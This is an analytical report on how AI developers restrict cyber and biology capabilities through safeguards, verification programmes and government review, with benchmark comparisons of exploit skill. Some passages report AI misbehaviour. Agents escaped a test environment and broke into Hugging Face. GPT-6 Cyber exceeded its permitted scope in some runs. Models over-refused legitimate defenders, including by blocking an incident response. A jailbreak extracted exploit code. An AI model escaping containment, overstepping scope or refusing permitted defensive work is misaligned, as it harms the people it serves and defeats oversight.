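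On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. The blog cyber-koscak-ai notes that Opus 4.6 had scored 73.8%, so this skill fell slightly while the model improved at most other work. The drop is only weak evidence that the reduction succeeded, because Anthropic had earlier published a CyberGym score of 67% for Opus 4.6, and the gap between that model's two scores is far larger than the 0.7-point drop to Opus 4.7.

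CyberGym also understates how far behind Opus 4.7 was, because it doesn't require a working exploit. On the Firefox exploit test, Anthropic recorded success rates of 1.2% for Opus 4.7 and 70.8% for Mythos Preview. On AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, Opus 4.7 averaged 48.6%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

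Testing a classifier on a weak model is fairly safe. If the classifier misses a request for a browser exploit, the attacker gets help from a model that can rarely write one, and Anthropic can study the miss. The safeguards improved somewhat over the next six weeks. With them on, Opus 4.7 still reproduced 7.1% of the CyberGym flaws, while Opus 4.8 reproduced only 1.0%, although it was more skilled. But expert attackers have little reason to spend a week trying to bypass the safeguards on a model that can't do much for them, so Anthropic probably learns more from such a trial about false positives than about determined attacks. Even the false positives were far from solved when Fable 5 came out in June.

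### Better at finding flaws than at exploiting them

Anthropic says it deliberately avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Their hacking skills improved anyway. Anthropic compared them with Mythos 5 in tests without safeguards:

| Test | Opus 4.8 (May) | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5 (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it could take control of the program | 0 | 4 | 13 |
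| Firefox: trials with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: trials with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: milestones reached | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The gap between finding and exploiting flaws is clearest on OSS-Fuzz. The model gets an entry point into one of about 830 parts of open-source programs and, with no hint about where a flaw might be, has to find one and build as much of an exploit as it can. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5, but gained full control of a program less than a third as often. It found flaws slightly more often than Mythos Preview, which had found them on 76.7% of targets. On this measure, anyone could now use a model as good at finding flaws as the one Anthropic had withheld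 in April.

The gap is narrower on ExploitBench, where Opus 5 produced three-quarters as many full exploits as Mythos 5. This test gives the model a known flaw and its patch, so much of the investigation is already done. The jump from 2 full exploits to 99 in two months, without cyber training, makes it unlikely that Opus 5 is simply bad at exploitation.

AISI saw even less difference, judging an early version of Opus 5 and both Mythos models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once inside. The early version finished the simulated company network "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to both Mythos models. On "Doing Life", a similar network with antivirus software and other basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but was less consistent than the Mythos models in the later stages.

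These results are compatible with the weaker Firefox score. AISI builds its networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can make progress without developing a difficult exploit. Many real networks have the same weaknesses, and a model's limited skill at browser exploits does little to protect them.

### Why the skill grows without cyber training

Finding a vulnerability is much like ordinary debugging. To find out why a program crashes on a long file name, a programmer has to follow the name through the code to the point where it overruns the space set aside for it. An attacker looks for the same mistake. A model that learns to debug well will therefore learn to find many vulnerabilities, even without hacking exercises. AISI similarly sees cyberattack skills as a by-product of progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

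Exploiting the flaw takes more steps, some of which are rare in normal programming. The attacker may need to arrange the computer's memory so that the overrun changes one particular value, then get past defences designed to prevent this. A model without cyber training has had less practice at these steps.

Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step right 90% of the time and another 98%, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. They would succeed 73% and 94% of the time on a 3-step task, but 12% and 67% of the time on a 20-step task. This exaggerates the effect, since real models can often correct their mistakes, but it helps explain how models can be close in general ability and far apart at exploitation. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability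 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3, a small gap compared with the one in their Firefox results.

The same arithmetic suggests that leaving out cyber training can't limit hacking skill for long. Each general improvement in coding makes every step of an exploit a little more reliable, which can steeply raise the rate of complete exploits. The Opus models' success rate on the Firefox test rose from 1.2% to 8.8% to 52.4% in a little over three months.

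It is also unclear how much leaving cyber tasks out of training achieved. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the remaining gap between the two models as deliberate. The test results offer some support. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the general index, slightly above the 161 scored by Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5. Opus 5 still wrote far fewer exploits than Mythos 5, so something other than general ability limited its hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that model size matters too, because larger models gain most on the hardest tasks. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview makes this more plausible. If that model's hacking skills also came from general improvements, the missing cyber tasks can't be the whole reason that Opus 5 is weaker. To separate the causes, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise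 identical models, one with cyber tasks and one without.

### Lighter safeguards for Opus 5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* predicted that the model's cyber classifiers would intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Mowshowitz found a similar drop in Anthropic's results on FrontierBench, a set of difficult software tasks, where the share that triggered a classifier fell from 42% to 5%.

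The main change let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. The classifiers also wrongly blocked less of the work that Anthropic had always meant to allow, such as writing secure code, patching known flaws and responding to break-ins. They still blocked penetration testing, writing exploits, and searching for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that most software companies ship to customers. Vetted users could have some of these blocks removed.

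Anthropic treats source code and binaries differently because a program's developers have its source code, while an outsider often has only the binary. This reasoning works for a company's private software but not for open-source projects, whose code anyone can download. A criminal can therefore ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in a widely used open-source library. Anthropic is relying on the next stage being harder, since the model is worse at writing exploits and the classifiers should block attempts to write them. The rule also hinders some defenders. A hospital that wants to check the software in its scanners usually has no source code, and Mowshowitz notes that blocking binary searches favours companies that release only binaries.

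The 85% figure doesn't seem to come from letting more attacks through. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers caught nearly the same share of harmful requests as Fable 5's did. Among outside testers, Trajectory Labs completed one harmful task in about 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to work widely. 10a Labs completed none in 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker completed none with 150 attempts at each task.

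Mowshowitz asked why Anthropic couldn't give Fable the improved classifiers as well. Better classifiers and a more permissive rule don't require a weaker model, but a weaker model reduces the harm from a mistake, so a narrower safety margin is easier to accept. Unlike Fable, Opus 5 also had no data retention requirement for ordinary users.

### Leaving a skill out or guarding it

If a model can't write a good exploit, an attacker can't get one from it with a jailbreak or a stolen account. Even stealing the weights won't help unless the attacker trains the model further. Limiting the skill also causes no false positives, because it doesn't require judging whether a customer's request is dangerous. A classifier has to make that judgment millions of times, and attackers can keep looking for its mistakes.

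The disadvantage is that Anthropic can't restore the skill for people who should have it. It can switch off a classifier for a vetted security team within minutes, but the team still gets the weaker model. Defenders use exploits to decide what to repair first. A bank with 300 suspected flaws and time to fix 20 this month needs to know which ones an attacker could use. Opus 5 can give the bank a long list but is less able to show which flaws are exploitable. When patching is already the bottleneck, as it was for many of Glasswing's open-source projects, a model that finds far more flaws than it can prove serious may add to the backlog.

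Limiting Opus 5's hacking skill hurt defenders less because Anthropic also had a restricted tier. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 for exploits while everyone else searched their code with Opus 5. A developer with only one model would have to deny the skill to everyone or rely on its classifiers. The loss fell mainly on competent defenders outside Glasswing, including many smaller security firms.

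Anthropic's two approaches also depend on each other. Fable's fallback, which passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8, protects people only because Opus 4.8 is poor at exploits. If the fallback model were as skilled as Mythos 5, passing requests to it would offer little protection.

### Missing skills and untested skills

A low score can mean that a model lacks a skill or that the test failed to bring it out. Anthropic removes the production safeguards for these tests, which rules out one cause of misleadingly low scores, but test setup can also lower them. In one version of ExploitBench, the test software prompted Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early, which raised its average from 9.62 to 10.14 out of 16 milestones. AISI thought its own results would probably improve if models could write more text per attempt.

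A short time limit can also hide differences between models. On ExploitGym, where models try to exploit 869 known flaws, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with six hours. Easy tests create the same problem, and Anthropic dropped CyberGym for Opus 5 because the best models were close to the maximum score.

An attacker can also make up for what the model lacks. Someone who knows how to exploit browsers could do the difficult steps themselves and leave the rest to Opus 5, or connect it to tools that no evaluator tried. Benchmarks in which the model works alone don't measure what it can do with such help.

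Developers can end up testing a model less thoroughly when they have withheld a stronger one. Anthropic says it may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, for models that don't advance the frontier. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz warned of double counting, in which a developer withholds one model as too dangerous and then takes fewer precautions with another because it is weaker. Mowshowitz didn't think this had happened with Opus 4.8, because Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview acceptable in every area except cyber. For hacking, however, being weaker than Mythos is a low standard of safety.

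### Opus 5.5 and the return to stronger guarding

In early September, Mythos 5.1 was still well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests. Opus 5.5 closed that gap on 22 September, when Anthropic reported that it equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. On CyScenarioBench, Opus 5 completed 33.7% of the attacks in July, while Anthropic's November figures put Opus 5.5 at 67.6% without safeguards. If Anthropic ran the same scenarios both times, the rate doubled in one generation.

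Once the model had the skill, Anthropic went back to relying more on classifiers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that Anthropic applied the same protections to Opus 5.5 as to Fable 5.1 because the two models had similar abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The rules on hacking stayed the same as for Opus 5, but Anthropic temporarily widened the safety margin, accepting more false positives while it worked on the classifiers. Anthropic therefore kept the permission to search source code with a more skilled model, but the narrower margin apparently depended on the model being weak.

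Six days later, Anthropic extended the stronger safeguards to a cheaper line of models. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet to ship with cyber safeguards and that it beat Anthropic's flagship on a test of coding by AI agents. In July, Sonnet 5 had produced no full exploits on ExploitBench.

Opus 4.8 is still the fallback model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity requests to Opus 5.5 go to it. Anthropic can't simply replace it with a newer Opus, because Opus 5 and 5.5 are much better at writing exploits. But Opus 4.8 falls further behind at ordinary programming with each new model, so developers lose more when their harmless requests are sent to it by mistake.

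## Verification programmes for security and biology researchers

In a verification programme, users who prove who they are and what work they do get a model with fewer safeguards. This gives the developer more information than the wording of a request. Users apply to these programmes, whereas Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing itself. OpenAI opened a verification programme for security researchers in February 2026, two months before Glasswing began. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program started with its public models and by November included Mythos 5.2. Both companies also have more selective programmes for biologists.

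### What OpenAI asks of applicants

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for security work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that the company's classifiers for suspicious activity might interfere with some legitimate work. Individuals could avoid much of this interference by passing an automated identity check. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only tier. OpenAI still barred verified users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission.

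In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals verify their identity on a web page, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). A source cited in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) said government agencies go through the same vetting as businesses.

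OpenAI may ask applicants to describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. It does not approve everyone, and a large contract does not guarantee access to the most permissive model. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not share or resell their access.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI therefore wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. But an identity check shows only who someone is, so a criminal with a genuine passport will pass. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. These criteria require judgement, which makes the programme less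 objective than its stated principles suggest. The last one also favours large companies, because their work protects more people.

OpenAI has tightened its account security rules in stages. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to log in with a phishing-resistant method, so that a fake login page could not capture their credentials. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system met this standard. From 1 September, OpenAI required hardware security keys for every individual account in Daybreak, the wider security programme that now includes Trusted Access, so that a stolen password would not be enough to log in.

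Approved users don't automatically get zero data retention. OpenAI warned that it might limit such arrangements for its permissive models, particularly when customers use them through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about who is making a request and why. Without any records, it would have little chance of discovering that it had approved the wrong person.

### One request at three levels

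In May OpenAI described three levels of access. The public got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with looser classifiers, for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with penetration testing.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a request for a working exploit of a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The flaw had been public for five months, and a defender might need the exploit to check that a repair has worked. If an ordinary user asks, either a classifier flags the request or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The same model writes the exploit for a verified defender, along with a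 deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5 declines, even with trusted access, and offers to help check whether the user's own systems are at risk. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack, tries it on a test service, breaks in and reports details of the machine. The upper two levels therefore differ largely in whether the model will run the exploit, since it will write one at either level. A domain name doesn't show whether the user has permission to attack the server, so OpenAI requires stronger verification and closer monitoring at the top level.

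### A model trained to comply

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber as a separate model, mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every security test. A separate model was necessary because some refusals come from training and remain when a developer turns off the classifiers.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models without the classifiers that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the models in each tier completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits.

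| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers raised the rate by only half a percentage point. OpenAI chose difficult, high-risk requests for this test, so the figures don't show how often Blue users are refused in everyday defensive work. For advanced work, however, Blue approval helps little. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model in May, left more than two-fifths of these requests unanswered, and security researchers had complained to OpenAI about its persistent refusals.

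The restricted tier changed how OpenAI trained its models. Vetting customers let the company train a model that completes 95% of such requests, even though it could hardly sell that model to the public. It also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding unknown flaws and chaining exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. A permissive model is more dangerous if someone steals its weights, because the thief doesn't have to remove its refusals.

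GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI rated its hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework, up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI's researchers also used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. Vetted users now get a more capable model as well as more permission, since GPT-6 Cyber outperforms the general model GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

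Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* reports that the model carries out 96% of requests to build exploits and 97% of authorised red-teaming requests. Because the model refuses so few requests, OpenAI relies more on controlling where and how customers use it. By default, API requests must come from approved networks, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's permissions. OpenAI also limits requests that could severely damage critical infrastructure. A few Daybreak Red customers got the model first, and the rest were to follow over the next few weeks.

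Some of these controls guard against the model's own behaviour. Vetting can establish that a penetration tester is honest, but not that an AI agent will attack only the tester's chosen target. In tests without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its permitted scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If customers start 100,000 runs a month, the lower rate would still mean about 70 cases. Newsbricks reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within scope in every test run when OpenAI added its safety instructions.

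### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic gives verified users a model with the same weights as the public version, which makes it easier to apply what it learns from one version to the other. OpenAI has another model to test each time it trains a cyber variant. It released GPT-5.6-Cyber without a system card and promised to publish one later.

The Cyber Verification Program initially gave approved organisations looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. In June, Anthropic said it intended to offer Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, the programme still covered only Opus and Sonnet. By November, security teams could apply for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

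At first, OpenAI was much more willing to give people access. In May, The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* contrasted OpenAI's three access levels with the roughly 40 organisations then using Mythos Preview. It also cited a source who considered GPT-5.5-Cyber about as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, the companies judged similar risks very differently, although OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.5-Cyber itself to defenders of critical infrastructure.

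A security team can't easily tell which company's restricted model is better. Anthropic's product page lists scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, but the two companies ran different tasks. A fair comparison would need a tester with access to both models.

### Giving defenders the results without the model

In August Anthropic found a way to help unvetted defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users direct the model themselves. Users who receive only a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert, have far less opportunity to use the model for harm.

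Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, lets an Enterprise customer select a collection of code for Mythos 5 to search for vulnerabilities. The customer gets a list of findings, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested repair. The customer can then work on the repair with whichever Claude models they already have, and a person must approve it. The customer cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit at any point in this process. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, where it would do a fixed task in the background.

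OpenAI had made a similar move in June. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's partner programme let security companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products and services for their customers. OpenAI extended this approach in August, and firms including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike could build the models into their own offerings.

Output-only access could reach many organisations that would never apply to a verification programme. A small hospital may have nobody who can write an exploit or explain to OpenAI why it needs one, but it can install a patch. Output-only access also makes vetting mistakes less harmful, because a dishonest customer gets much less than they would from using the model directly.

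A list of vulnerabilities is useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that customers own, but someone could submit an open-source library and use a different model to develop an exploit from the findings. Source-code searches on Opus 5 carry the same risk.

Output-only access also suits some defensive tasks better than others. It suits code scanning because the task is fixed and the result is predictable. But an investigator responding to a break-in has to read each answer before deciding what to ask next, and these products don't allow that.

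The arrangement also increases the advantage of security companies with access, because they can sell the results to everyone without it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview.

### How often models refuse defenders

Complaints about refusals were common throughout 2026. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) measured refusals on 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, yet the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague and evasive answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests for help strengthening a system's defences and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused no requests to analyse logs, a task that requires little of the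 vocabulary attackers use.

These rates don't describe current products, because the three models in the study date from 2024. They also varied greatly, from 6.6% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The more lasting result is that models refused more often when a request mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team. They refused 21.8% of these requests but only 11.6% of the others. Defenders may have been more likely to explain themselves when a request sounded dangerous, so Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations and tried the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

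One good argument for verification programmes is that a user's claim to have permission is unreliable. Anyone can type it, and people trying to jailbreak a model often do. A verification programme lets the developer check the claim once, outside the conversation, and attach the result to the user's account.

Security researchers have to be verified before an emergency. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, Claude Opus and Fable blocked some of the work because they misidentified it as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco (2026) points out in *The safety penalty* that this delayed the response, and that most organisations would not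 have had the expertise to switch.

Bianco, of Cisco's security research group Talos, recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready. Bianco argues that attackers don't face the same delays because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. The Vanguard USA reports a similar complaint from researchers, who said Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

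In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues for making strong hacking skills widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. Defenders could gain more than attackers from equal access because they outnumber attackers and control the software under attack. Attackers also have good reason to avoid a service that monitors them.

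Saxe is probably right about skilled attackers who can run and modify their own models. The argument is weaker for people with little training, who may well try the most convenient service first. Monitoring also finds some abuse only after the model has helped. The argument depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. If they are only a few months behind, a verification programme protects people for those few months, and the benefit in that time has to outweigh the burden on defenders.

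### Who gains and who loses from vetting

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a security programme and 10 of them are malicious. A fairly good vetting process might stop 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 5% of the others.

| Applicants | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9,990 legitimate | About 9,490 | About 500 |
| 10 malicious | 1 | 9 |

Most legitimate applicants get the model, and the public benefits when they repair flaws. The main losers are the 500 defenders the developer rejected and anyone harmed by the one attacker it admitted. Fewer than 2% of the rejected applicants are malicious, so a rejection is almost no evidence that someone is dangerous. If a developer shared its rejections with other companies, it would mostly cast suspicion on honest people.

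Verification errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across applicants. A bank can easily document its security team, but a freelance researcher may have only a few bug reports and a personal website. Attackers who get through are also likely to be among the best prepared, perhaps with a front company and a plausible project. Stopping 90% of malicious applicants may therefore prevent much less than 90% of the harm.

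Approved accounts also become targets for theft. If thieves take over one in a thousand of them each year, about nine intruders will get access, as many as the vetting kept out. OpenAI's requirement for hardware keys could therefore matter as much as its application form. The nine rejected attackers can also turn to open-weight models, so rejecting them only denies them whatever the restricted model can do that open-weight models can't.

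Few real values are available for this calculation. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but a count of people admitted doesn't show how many applied or why others were rejected. There is also little public evidence on misuse by approved users. Both companies could publish rejection rates by country and size of organisation without helping attackers, and could report how many approved accounts they later closed for abuse.

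The clearest known exclusion is by country. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, though the company was working with the US government to admit organisations elsewhere. Three months earlier, it had extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries. A foreign hospital may run the same software as an American one and face the same attackers, so location is a poor indicator of how much a hospital needs the model.

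Small organisations face a different barrier, since someone must find time to apply and then use the model well. Money can help with the second. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with few resources, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. Neither fund makes it easier for a small security firm to prove that it is trustworthy.

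### Biology from Fable 5 to the Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic said it put a broad block on biology and chemistry in Fable 5 because it was worried about well-funded groups using its models for very risky research and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

Its main example was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to carry gene therapies into cells. Changing the virus's genes can improve the therapy but can also stop the virus's outer shell from forming properly. The models had to predict how particular changes would affect the shell's assembly. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied candidates whose results it had not published, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for the task, but they outperformed specialised protein models.

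The ability is dual use because someone trying to alter a dangerous virus also needs to know which changes will leave it intact. But the test falls far short of showing that Mythos 5 could design such a virus. Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict here. A weapon would also depend on harder traits, such as how the virus spreads, and on laboratory work that a prediction can't replace. The result is weaker evidence of any specific threat than it is that the models' biological skills can exceed what their developer trained them to do.

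Since Anthropic narrowed the block in August, Fable has passed biology research questions to Opus 5, but it still passes hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Biologists therefore lose less capability than security researchers when Fable redirects their requests.

How much biologists lose without access to Mythos varies with the task. In laboratory tests, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to a chosen target did so, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. That comparison doesn't show how far Mythos is ahead of the Opus models these biologists can use. In Anthropic's November results for this kind of design, Opus 5.5 without safeguards came within three percentage points of Mythos 5.2, so for this task the safeguards may matter more to a scientist than the choice of model.

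The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professional researchers access to the Mythos version. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government, which also helped enrol the first participants. Anthropic had announced it by September, and life scientists could apply by November. Approval changes only the biology safeguards, so those against hacking stay in place.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is harder to enter. It is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and they apply through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended research. Individual security researchers can verify their identity on a web page, but the program has no equivalent page, so an independent biologist has no obvious way to get access.

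Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments and plans early drug development in areas that traditional companies find unprofitable. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic now decides which outside researchers can use a tool that its own scientists already have, though it may never compete with most of the scientists who apply to its programme.

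### Why biology is harder to vet

In a security programme, the developer can assess an applicant's character, check whether a company owns a server, restrict access to an approved network and monitor what the model attacks. Misuse also often leaves evidence, because victims report break-ins and investigators can study the code. A developer that approves the wrong person therefore has a reasonable chance of finding out and closing the account.

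In biology, the answer to the same question about a virus can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and nobody owns a virus the way a bank owns its servers. The AI developer also can't see the laboratory where the experiments take place. Qualifications are a poor safeguard because, although a university post makes an applicant look more trustworthy, the people best able to misuse the answers are trained biologists with good equipment.

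Whether a programme is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the possible harm, as some invented values for the earlier example show. If access is worth $20,000 a year to each of the 9,490 legitimate users admitted, the total benefit is about $190 million a year. If the one malicious hacker admitted causes $5 million of damage, the programme is clearly worthwhile. But if the applicants are biologists, and the malicious one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that costs $1 trillion, the expected cost of admitting that person is $1 billion, more than five times the benefit.

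With those values, the vetting would have to stop more than 98% of malicious applicants for the programme to do more good than harm. Stricter checks might achieve this but would reject more legitimate researchers. If they stopped 99% of malicious applicants and turned away 30% of legitimate researchers, the benefit would fall to about $140 million and the expected harm to $100 million. The programme would still be narrowly worth running, but about 3,000 legitimate researchers would lack access.

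No developer could tell from experience whether its vetting stopped 90% or 99% of malicious applicants. With 10 such applicants, the difference is about one person, who would try hard to stay unnoticed. Developers can learn from mistakes in security programmes, but a biology programme may go years without a mistake and then have a catastrophic one. A developer could test its process with fake applications, though this would only measure how well it detects tricks its own testers think of.

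Monitoring can catch some of what vetting misses. In September Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned the accounts involved, reported them and used the findings to improve its safeguards. Business Standard reports that some people were sceptical of the disclosure. Even if Anthropic judged every case correctly, the number of cases it found is weak evidence of how many it missed.

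Developers can also reduce the damage from a mistaken approval by limiting what their models will do for approved biologists. OpenAI lets its models answer these users' dual-use questions in more detail but still blocks help with weapons. Anthropic appears to have become more cautious. In June it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers, but by September it was offering them safeguards designed for professional research instead.

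## June 2026: the US government decides who may use a model

Until June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. That month the US government set up a voluntary process for reviewing models with strong hacking skills. Ten days later it barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. By the end of June, officials were approving the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

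The White House had already intervened less formally in the spring. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both existing Mythos users and the government.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to build a review process. They had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough at hacking to count as covered frontier models.

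The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners with officials. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some industry officials had pushed for 14.

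The 30-day period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains. Many news reports instead described it as a review before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, about two months before the public.

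Because the tests are classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat all developers alike. The order's definition concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous mainly for its skill in biology. A week later, Anthropic considered that risk serious enough to block almost all of biology on Fable 5.

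The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had reached few such organisations.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the launch (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had used a jailbreak to get exploit code from Fable.

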